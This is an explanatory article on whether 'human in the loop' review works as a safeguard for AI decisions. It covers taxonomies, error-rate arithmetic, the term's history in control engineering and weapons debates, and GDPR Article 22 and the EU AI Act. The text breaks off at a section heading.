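# "Human in the loop" as an assurance in AI governance

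## What the phrase says and what a control has to do

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a particular decision or action of an automated system. Governments, companies and armed forces use the phrase to reassure people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) that a person stays involved even when a machine scores, sorts or drafts. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, reports that the most commonly proposed safeguard for AI in high-stakes work is human review of an output before anyone acts on it. The phrase conveys little more than that a person is involved. Whether that reduces the risk depends on which cases reach the person, what they notice and what they can change.

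In the US state of Nevada, workers who are denied unemployment benefits can appeal, and a state employee called a referee hears the case and writes a ruling. In March 2026 the state's employment agency was about to give the drafting to a system run by Google, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The system reviews the hearing record, the documents and the relevant law, and drafts a ruling in about five minutes. The referee must then sign off on it. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the output as a recommendation to approve, deny or modify the claim.

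Suppose the system recommends refusal and the referee signs. The state can truthfully say that a person took part in the decision, but the signature doesn't show whether the referee went back to the evidence or glanced at the last line. The agency expects the review to take 10 to 30 minutes. Its contract with Google requires that state workers judge at least nine in ten of the system's rulings correct, which leaves as many as one in ten for the referee to catch. In tests, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency's director told The Nevada Independent that these faults had since been fixed. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the agency's entry for an award, calls the human-in-the-loop design "fundamental" and claims that the tool cuts turnaround times by up to 75%, but gives no figure for the errors that referees find.

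Writers on the subject sort such arrangements by preposition. A person *in* the loop takes part in the particular decision. A person *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. With humans *out of* the loop (some authors write "off"), the system decides and acts, and no person can step in at the time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the difference between "in" and "on" causally. With a person in the loop, there is no output without their contribution. With a person on the loop, the system produces outputs by default, and the person can block or change them. Two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation show the same difference. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. On the next, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

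The labels apply to individual decisions, so several can apply to one machine. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and effectively out of the loop for the emergency braking.

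Human oversight is the broader term used in law and policy, and covers people who monitor, question, override or stop an AI system. Baum and Laux want to reserve it for someone who is prepared and able to intervene. For them, an official who must click "approve" every time, and does so out of habit, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Approving outputs without examining them is called rubber-stamping. A subtler problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alert, despite other evidence.

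A control is a testable measure aimed at a specific failure, with a known effect on how likely or how harmful that failure is. For example, a second pharmacist's recount of certain prescriptions is a control if the pharmacy knows roughly how many miscounts the recount finds. A human in the loop can be a control in this sense, but the phrase does not specify a failure or an effect.

### One phrase, several arrangements

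Nevada's plan requires human approval of every output. Covered California, California's health insurance marketplace, uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean review of exceptions. Its system checks the documents that applicants send in as proof of income or residency. Google Cloud's press release *Covered California Partners with Google Public Sector to Use AI* (2026) describes a method in which the software handles the vast majority of verifications and sends complex or ambiguous cases to staff. This can focus limited staff attention on doubtful cases, provided that the software can identify them, but mistakes that look routine get no human review.

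A third possibility is to review a sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a version that checks the reviewers themselves, in which an auditor examines some of the cases where the human agreed with the machine and looks for rubber-stamping. Review can also happen after the fact. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read logs of conversations between students and an AI and commented on the quality of its answers, which the students had already received. Baum and Laux note that this kind of review can improve what the system does next but cannot change the decision already made. A delayed review can still change a decision if it happens before the decision takes effect, as when an agency holds back a week's decisions until someone has looked at the batch.

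Utah's unemployment office fits none of these neatly. Its AI questions claimants and writes summaries and timelines for the staff who decide the claims. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026) says that a human-in-the-loop model gives those staff "full oversight". The staff do make the decisions, but they work from a file that the AI has prepared. If the summary leaves out a fact, the official may have no wrong recommendation to reject and no reason to look for what is missing.

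Most of these arrangements differ in coverage, the share of a system's outputs that a person reviews before they take effect. Coverage is 100% under Nevada's plan. In California it is a minority of outputs, but the press release does not give the figure. When a person reviews a sample before release, coverage is the sample's share of all outputs. Review after the fact has zero coverage, however careful it is.

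### What the person can change

Coverage measures how many outputs reach a person. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines how far that person's answer can change the result. To define this precisely, it uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a step-by-step program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. The power to halt the machine with no output does not count.

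Three kinds of involvement follow:

- In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real question. The person can stop it and do nothing else, so whatever comes out depends on the input alone. In the language of the field, the machine computes a total function by itself.
- In an *endpoint action* the machine asks exactly one real question and then halts, with the answer as its output. This matches what computer scientists call a many-one reduction, a way of solving one problem by a single, final call on a solver for another.
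- In an *involved interaction* the machine asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance, and can use each answer in working out the next. This matches a Turing reduction, which allows repeated calls.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. It can offer one route, which the driver takes or ignores. It can offer several routes (fastest, most fuel-efficient, most reliable) and let the driver choose. Or the driver can type "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner may ask a series of questions about times and luggage, then suggest taking the train.

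Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, since the person has more chances to spot trouble and more influence once they do. But it also makes the process harder to predict and makes it harder for courts to say who was responsible. The argument is about what a design makes possible, and they acknowledge that real people are not oracles. They give the example that a fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ options, about a million, which no human could manage. A designer can also ask pointless questions, or collect an important answer and then ignore it. Chiodo and colleagues observe that it is much harder to show how much the human will actually do than to show that there is a human in the loop, which is easy.

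The formal schemes disagree about how to classify an official who may only sign or refuse to sign. Baum and Laux place her in the loop because nothing happens without her signature. Chiodo and colleagues class her as a trivial monitor because she cannot alter the ruling, and they group trivial monitors with humans on the loop. "Trivial" is a technical term here, and the power to stop a machine may be the most important one anybody has. Nevada's referees keep full authority over the decision, according to Nevada DETR, so theirs looks like an endpoint action, though neither scheme records whether a referee reads the file.

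Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight, based mostly on timing and purpose. Control acts before or during operation and aims to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give firms a reason to avoid them. Oversight that is meant to prevent failures therefore needs a control as well, because a supervisor who spots an anomaly in time must also be able to stop or change the system. Whether a check counts as control or oversight depends partly on where the firm draws the system's boundary. An inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the line's control if the firm treats making and inspecting as one system, and oversees it from outside if the firm treats them as two. Manheim and Homewood leave that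 choice to management, but insist that the firm then write down which risk the person addresses, what has to hold for the check to work and how it can fail. Without such an argument, they say, stating that there is a human in the loop does not show meaningful supervision.

*Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. The definition deliberately doesn't require the human to be effective, so a person who rubber-stamps decisions still counts. Two of the three scholars had used stricter definitions in earlier work. They loosened them to survey the law as it stands, because the law regularly puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. A definition limited to effective humans would exclude those cases.

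One example comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and began to seize wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its accusations wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what reviewers added. But under the loose definition, we can say that the reviewed cases had a human in the loop and that nearly half of those accusations were false, without first arguing about whether the reviewers counted as being in the loop.

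Crootof and colleagues also call their own definition misleading, because it focuses attention on the person nearest the decision, when designers, managers and the people who choose the training data also shape the result. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how one describes the task. If an elevator's task is to move the car up and down, no human has been in the loop since the operators left, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it.

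### The arithmetic of a check

What would the person have to do to be a control on wrong decisions? *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks oversight into steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene. A radiologist notices that the AI has misread a scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. If any step fails, the error stands. That makes the chance of correcting an error a product of separate rates, and each of them is something an organisation could measure:

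- *e*, the system's error rate: the share of its outputs that are wrong
- *c*, coverage: the share of outputs that a person reviews before they take effect
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs under review that the reviewer recognises as wrong
- *a*, the correction rate: the share of recognised errors that the reviewer can put right in time
- *f*, the false override rate: the share of correct outputs under review that the reviewer changes to wrong ones

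The error rate after review is then

**e(1 − c·d·a) + (1 − e)·c·f**

The first term is the errors that survive the check, and the second is the errors that the check creates.

In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. A person reviews all 10,000 (c = 1), recognises 40% of the errors (d = 0.4) and can fix 90% of those in time (a = 0.9). That removes 180 errors, or 36%, and leaves 320. But the reviewer also wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions (f = 2%), which adds 190 errors. The total is 510, a final error rate of 5.1%, slightly worse than with no reviewer. If the false override rate is 1%, the reviewer adds only 95 errors and the final rate falls to about 4.2%.

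Rearranging the formula gives the break-even point. Review lowers the error rate only if f is smaller than e·d·a/(1 − e), which in this example is about 1.9%. Coverage isn't in this expression, so reviewing more cases increases the size of the effect but doesn't determine whether review helps or harms. The break-even point does depend on the system's own error rate. If engineers cut that rate from 5% to 1%, the break-even point drops to about 0.36%, and the same reviewer who helped before, with a false override rate of 1%, now raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

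An organisation also cannot simply tell its reviewers to be more suspicious, because d and f in the formula tend to rise together. Crootof and colleagues point out that people who try to find more of the cancerous lesions in a set of skin photographs will typically flag more benign ones as well.

The formula assumes that the reviewed cases are no different from the rest, which is false by design when people review only exceptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first reviewer (f = 2%) sees only 20% of the 10,000 cases. If someone picks them at random, the final error rate is 5.0%. If the system picks them and they include 60% of its errors, the rate is about 4.3%. A system that refers easy cases for review but not its confident mistakes would leave more errors than random selection.

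It also assumes a yes-or-no decision, in which overturning a wrong answer produces the right one. Nevada's rulings do not fully fit this assumption, since a referee can reject a wrong refusal and replace it with a wrong modification, or approve the right outcome for reasons that cite the wrong law. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues more broadly that a person can sensibly weigh a narrow tool's score against what they know of the context, but a long, fluent analysis replaces the reasoning they would have used to check it.

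This arithmetic weights every error equally, although wrongly denying someone an income and wrongly paying a claim are different harms. Accuracy is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop. Others include protecting the dignity of the person the decision affects and slowing the process down.

Time enters the formula only through a, so the formula leaves out the harm a check can do by delaying action when the machine is right. Chiodo and colleagues give the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral as an example. Fire alarms in France do not alert the fire brigade automatically, because of the risk of false call-outs, so a person has to confirm the fire first. The alarm was correct, but the guard who went to check climbed the wrong staircase, in the building next door, and more than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

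## How the phrase moved from control engineering to AI policy

The phrase "in the loop" comes from the work of control engineers, who were measuring how long people take to respond decades before governments had AI policies. The loop is a feedback circuit. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the set temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A person who does the comparing or switching is in the loop.

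Nobody has established who first used the phrase. Engineers were writing about components "in the loop" by the late 1940s, and versions of the phrase that mention a person appeared in print in the 1950s, probably after years of spoken use. The idea is a little older. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener worked on a device to predict the path of an enemy aircraft and treated the gun crew and the enemy pilot as parts of the same feedback system.

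### A working part of the circuit

Early engineers wanted the human part of a system to behave predictably. Birmingham and Taylor (1954), in *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, argued that people respond more precisely and consistently when their task is simple, at least over short periods. They concluded that designers should leave the complicated work to the machinery, so that the person need only act as a "simple amplifier". McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, put more weight on people's ability to adapt, which makes them unusual components.

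"Man in the Loop" (Smith, 1967) is a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a series of manuals for NASA. It begins with early aircraft, which were unstable without a pilot's constant corrections. By the 1960s autopilots kept aircraft stable, and the pilot had become more of a manager.

Smith set out a formula for a trained operator whose task is to keep a moving error near zero, for example by holding a needle on a mark. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

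**Y(ω) = K · e^(−jωτ) · (1 + jωT₁) / [(1 + jωT₂)(1 + jωT₃)]**

Here ω is how fast the error swings back and forth, j is the square root of −1, and Y gives the size and timing of the operator's response relative to the error. The other symbols describe the person:

- *τ* is the reaction delay, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.
- *T₃* is the lag of nerves and muscles, for which engineers commonly used 0.1 seconds.
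- *K* is how strongly the operator reacts to an error of a given size.
- *T₁* is how far the operator anticipates where the error is heading (up to 2.5 seconds).
- *T₂* is how much the operator smooths the response (up to 20 seconds).

Operators adjust *K*, *T₁* and *T₂* to suit the machine without thinking about it, but they have much less control over the delay, τ. If τ is 0.2 seconds and nothing else in the circuit compensates, an error that oscillates 2.5 times a second will have reversed by the time the correction arrives, so the correction makes it worse.

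The formula describes steady tracking. Smith warned that it cannot predict the response to a sudden change, and that an operator may need as long as 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to a new situation, which can be catastrophic in an emergency. Still, in this use of the phrase, people could check whether the human was in the loop, because an unstable aircraft's movements would soon show if its pilot had stopped paying attention.

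In simulation, the person's job was to help designers find faults before anyone relied on the aircraft, rather than to catch faults in service. Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles*, insisted that a flight simulator should use a real pilot and not a mathematical stand-in. Three test pilots used a basic simulator, which showed altitude as a line on a screen and airspeed on a meter, to find the slowest comfortable speed for approaching an aircraft carrier. Their average choices for four airplane configurations came within 3 knots of the speeds from real flights. The match held only where the difficulty of controlling altitude set the limit. Poor visibility from the cockpit, for instance, would raise the real speed.

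### From operating to supervising

Smith also saw a difficulty with pilots who no longer did much flying. By convention a person on board has command, so the pilot needs enough information to judge the automatic system and some way to interrupt it. But to take over a control loop, the pilot must already have been following it actively. Smith reasoned that if the pilot must be as ready as an essential part of the loop, the designer may as well make the pilot essential to it. The drawback is that the pilot may then do work that a machine could have done efficiently.

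Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an alternative to steering remote vehicles by hand. Signals to a vehicle on the moon or the seabed arrive late, so a person steering it by hand has to make a small movement and wait to see the result. Under what Sheridan called supervisory control, a computer on the vehicle runs its own fast loop, comparing sensor readings with their targets and adjusting the motors. The human sets goals, gives the computer instructions, monitors it, and takes over or reprograms it when necessary. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) calls this a real human-in-the-loop system because information travels from the sensors to the person and instructions travel back, and contrasts it with most of the AI decision systems that now carry the label.

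In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. Sheridan later revised the wording with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). In paraphrase, the levels are:

1. The computer gives no help. The human decides and acts.
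2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

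The line between a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop" falls between levels 5 and 6. A Nevada referee who must sign an AI's draft ruling is at about level 5. At level 7 and above, the person learns of an action too late to prevent it, if at all.

The scale ranks systems by who acts and who is informed, but it doesn't measure how carefully the person checks. A single number may also not show which parts of a task are automated, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each to have its own level. In Utah's unemployment office, for example, the AI does much of the gathering and analysis, while officials still choose the action.

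### What Bainbridge warned about

By the early 1980s, many factory and flight-deck operators had become supervisors of automated systems. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this could make their work harder.

She starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. But designers are human too, and their mistakes become part of the system. They also automate what they know how to automate, which tends to be the easier part of the job. The operator is left with the tasks nobody could automate, and with watching for the machine's failures.

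Monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails are both hard to do well. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. When something does go wrong, the operator has to take control by hand, a skill that fades without use. They may need more skill than before, because a process that needs intervention is probably behaving oddly. An operator responding to an alarm also has to work out what the process has been doing, which they would already know if they had been running it themselves.

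An organisation may give a decision to a computer because the computer can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The supervisor then can't repeat the work in the time available, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The better the automation works, the less practice its supervisor gets. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, concludes that the systems that fail least often need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if manual control was impractical. She also noticed that the first generation of supervisors had learned their skills by doing the job manually, which their successors would not have done.

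Bainbridge reasoned from studies of industrial operators and pilots, and did not estimate how many errors a supervisor would miss. Her point about fading skills applies best to people who have stopped doing the work themselves. A benefits official who still decides some cases without the AI gets the practice that Bainbridge's operators lost. But her paper was published decades before governments began to offer a human in the loop as a safeguard for AI.

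### Permission to fire

In debates about weapons, the person's main job became to give or refuse permission. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan* (2009) already predicted a move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop", who would monitor how machines carried out certain decisions. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They sorted robotic weapons into three groups:

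- Human-*in*-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command.
- Human-*on*-the-loop weapons select targets and use force under the supervision of an operator who can override them.
- Human-*out-of*-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction.

The loop here is the sequence from choosing a target to firing at it, and a person can be in it by giving approval once. This made the phrase more useful in political argument, because it now referred to a specific and serious act and to the person who ordered it. But it no longer implied continuous contact between the person and the machine, as a pilot had. Human Rights Watch partly addressed this problem by counting an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Its definition of an in-the-loop weapon has no similar condition about how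 well the person understands the target.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, gives a more critical history, in which "in the loop" was an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and policymakers adopted "on the loop" to put more distance between people and machines. The engineering record only partly supports this. An early aircraft's pilot, for example, kept it stable but could not halt it in mid-air. Engineers themselves also moved people into supervisory roles, sometimes for good reasons such as signal delay.

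Leins and Kaspersen's description better fits Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm. They point out that he understood the warning system's limits, had the power to override it and had 30 minutes to decide.

### Teaching a model

Machine-learning researchers put people into a loop for a different purpose, which was to improve a model. It is unclear who first used "human in the loop" in this sense, but the methods are well documented. In active learning, a model trains on some labelled examples, picks an unlabelled example that it finds difficult, asks a person for the answer and trains again. A common rule is to pick the example *x* with the largest value of

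**1 − max P(label | x)**

where the second term is the probability the model gives to its favourite label. Suppose a spam filter puts the probability of spam at 98% for one email and 55% for another. The scores are 0.02 and 0.45, so it asks about the second. The person's time goes where an answer is likely to teach the model most.

The person can also take more of the initiative. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen described Crayons, a tool that lets a user paint over parts of an image to show a program what to recognise. The program displays its attempt, and the user paints corrections until the result is good enough.

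Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a loop, since the person's answers change the model and the updated model gives the person something new to correct, but they stress that its purpose is learning and that nobody designed it to provide oversight. The difference matters once the model is in use. One wrong label among thousands may do little harm to a spam filter, but wrongly approving one of a model's decisions can cost an applicant their income. The people who trained a model may also have finished their work before it makes its first real decision. A company could then truthfully claim to have used a human-in-the-loop method for a product whose decisions no human reviews.

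The rule for choosing examples also suits training better than the review of live cases, where it would let the model's confident mistakes through.

### Lawmakers repeat the designers' mistake

Lawmakers were adding people to automated processes and removing them long before AI policy existed. Jones examined five examples, mostly from the United States, and found a pattern like the one Bainbridge had described. Lawmakers aim to protect something, treat either the human or the machine as the problem, and add or remove a person without considering how the two work together. What they meant to protect may end up worse off.

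Jones's oldest example is the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, in which Congress required automatic couplers on freight cars to reduce injuries to railway workers. In 1894, one worker in 428 died and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, one in 357 died and one in 19 was injured. Jones blames legislators for ignoring how workers dealt with the cars and with each other. The figures alone can't prove that, because they cover all accidents, and changes in traffic or reporting could also have raised the rates. Deaths and injuries fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940, after the railways adopted broader safety programmes.

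Red-light cameras, a more recent case of taking the human out of the loop, reduce the number of drivers who run red lights. But Jones cites mounting evidence that they have made many intersections more dangerous, because drivers brake differently and cause more rear-end collisions. In privacy law, US courts have tended to find that the government has not searched someone's information until a human sees it. Jones argues that this rule encouraged agencies to collect enormous amounts of data automatically and keep people from looking at it.

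Rules that favour a human can also fail to address the problem they were made for. US regulators restrict automated political calls to mobile phones more tightly than calls that a person dials, although unwanted calls bother people whether a person or a machine makes them. Jones also criticises the European right to avoid decisions based solely on automated processing, which she says has protected people from neither human nor machine error. She gives no figures on outcomes, so this is the weakest of her examples. Her general remedy is to plan for the person and the machine together, including how they will detect and correct errors and whether each task is assigned to the right one.

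### The strands meet in AI policy

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group listed three approaches to human oversight:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- With a human *on the loop*, a person can intervene during the design of the system and monitor its operation.
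- With a human *in command*, a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

"On the loop" had changed meaning along the way. Human Rights Watch had used it for an operator who can override a particular attack. Under the expert group's definition, the person intervenes at the design stage and then monitors the system, but isn't explicitly given the power to stop an individual decision. Officials therefore have to ask which definition a speaker is using.

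"In command" was a newer term, which the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had promoted in 2017. It added the power to decide not to use a system, which the engineering phrase lacked. But someone can be in command of a system without seeing any of its decisions.

The expert group was more cautious about the human in the loop than many who now use the phrase. It wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It also advised that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. This is sensible if the oversight works, but the group defined its three approaches by what a person is able to do and set no minimum for how many errors that person should catch. If Bainbridge was right, overseers can become less able to correct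 a system that seldom needs correcting, so they need testing as well.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the present use of the phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. They argue that the human roles from all three fields now fall to the ordinary user of an AI system. That user is supposed to prevent accidental harm, as a pilot would, and to authorise important actions, as a weapons operator would. Their responses may also help to train the next model. A click on "approve" can be both an authorisation and training data, even if the user didn't read what they were approving.

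## How law makes a person's presence decide which rules apply

Many laws give people extra protection when a machine alone makes a decision about them. An organisation can therefore change its legal duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person never changes a decision.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. They include laws, bills, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools, and they take three approaches:

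- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, or attach conditions to them. All of these are laws or bills.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's choice is likely to have a high impact. Ten of the fourteen concern US tools that score defendants or families for risk, and these include court rulings that allowed such scores in sentencing.
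- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Washington State, for example, requires meaningful human review when its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions.

Green found the documents through searches, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Legislators have passed several important laws since, but the categories still fit most of the newer rules.

None of the seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely. Together they suggest that the person must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green accepts that laws often use standards that apply differently in different contexts. But he objects that nobody can tell from these documents whether a particular arrangement qualifies, and he would rather agencies produced evidence that their oversight works before they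 adopt an algorithm.

### How Article 22 switches on and off

The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, whether the article covers a refused loan, for example, depends on three questions:

1. Did someone or something make a decision about the person?
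2. Was the decision "based solely on automated processing"? This includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
3. Did the decision have legal effects for the person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?

If all three answers are yes, the lender may make the decision this way only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The lender must also tell applicants that it makes decisions this way, give them meaningful information about the logic involved, and explain the likely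 consequences.

If the answer to the second question is no, Article 22 doesn't apply. The rest of the GDPR still does, so the applicant can ask for a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. But the lender doesn't need one of the three justifications, and the applicant has no specific right to have a human look at the case.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths on automated decisions, points out that human review has two roles in data protection law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations may also have to provide it. Under Article 22 these roles can conflict. If a reviewer glances at a refusal before it goes out, the applicant may lose the right to a proper review afterwards.

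Read literally, "solely" excludes any decision in which a human played even a small part. Green argues that this may encourage organisations to add a person who approves whatever the system produces. He doesn't show how many have done so for that reason, and some may believe that their reviewers are deciding. He also observes that in criminal justice, child welfare and other high-stakes areas of government, a human usually makes the final decision already. A rule about solely automated decisions therefore doesn't cover many of the algorithms that have caused public outcry, even when no one is trying to evade it.

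Another practical difficulty is that the organisation is usually the first to classify its own decisions. If a lender concludes that its staff make the decisions, it won't send the notices that Article 22 decisions require. An applicant told only "we have decided" has little reason to suspect otherwise, and a regulator may never hear about the case.

Green notes that even when the right to human intervention applies, applicants have to know about it and use it after the decision has harmed them. Twelve of the laws and bills he surveyed include such a right. Some regulators have recognised the weakness of the word "solely". Canada's privacy commissioner, for example, dropped a call for restrictions modelled on the GDPR's.

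### When a reviewer is a token

In guidance revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected the literal reading. They wrote that human involvement counts only if the oversight is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise advised that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22.

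This guidance closes the most obvious loophole on paper, but it does not bind the courts. It also leaves open how an outsider could tell when a reviewer is only rubber-stamping decisions. According to Green, both bodies warned that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

The rate of agreement is weak evidence, however. Suppose a system is wrong in 1% of cases. Over 200 cases, a perfect reviewer would overrule it twice on average, while a reviewer who approved everything would never overrule it. With so few cases, chance could produce that difference. An employer could also tell staff to overturn a few decisions each month, which would improve the statistics but overturn some correct decisions. To distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, the regulator would need to know which of the system's decisions were wrong.

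### Decisions made before the reviewer arrives

A careful reviewer can still have little influence if a machine has already done most of the selecting. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), by Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, examines how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, some of them automated. If software chooses 50 of 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads those 50 closely, no human has considered the other 950. An employer that looks at the process as a whole can say that a human decides who gets the job. A candidate the software rejected could reply that the important decision was the one to exclude them.

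Binns and Veale also noted that it may be unclear which stage contains "the decision". They added that an early automated step can rule out outcomes that a later reviewer would have chosen, as when a system determines which loans a bank adviser can offer. They doubted that courts and regulators would find interpretations that were clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave a partial answer in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her general information but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

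The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the Article 22 rules, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the score worked.

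The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting a human at the last step. Even if a bank employee signs every refusal, the score can still count as a solely automated decision made earlier. But the court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A score that is one of several factors may fall outside the ruling, so the parties may still have to argue about how people actually use the score.

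### Regulating the oversight itself

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead makes human oversight one of the requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit (Article 14). Human involvement generally doesn't exempt such a system from the Act.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

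- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer therefore can't meet its duty by buying software with an "override" button and assigning an untrained worker to oversee it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watchlist, two qualified people must separately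 verify a match before anyone acts on it.

An exemption applies to some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task and don't materially influence the decision. It might cover software that converts applications into a standard format. It doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores candidates on their suitability remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every application.

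Article 14 comes closer to describing a control than the word "solely" does, because it connects oversight to risks and to the overseer's abilities. But it doesn't set a rate at which reviewers must detect errors, so a provider can show that its interface warns them about automation bias without showing that the warnings help them catch more errors.

These duties have not yet begun to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

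### Britain puts "meaningful" into the statute

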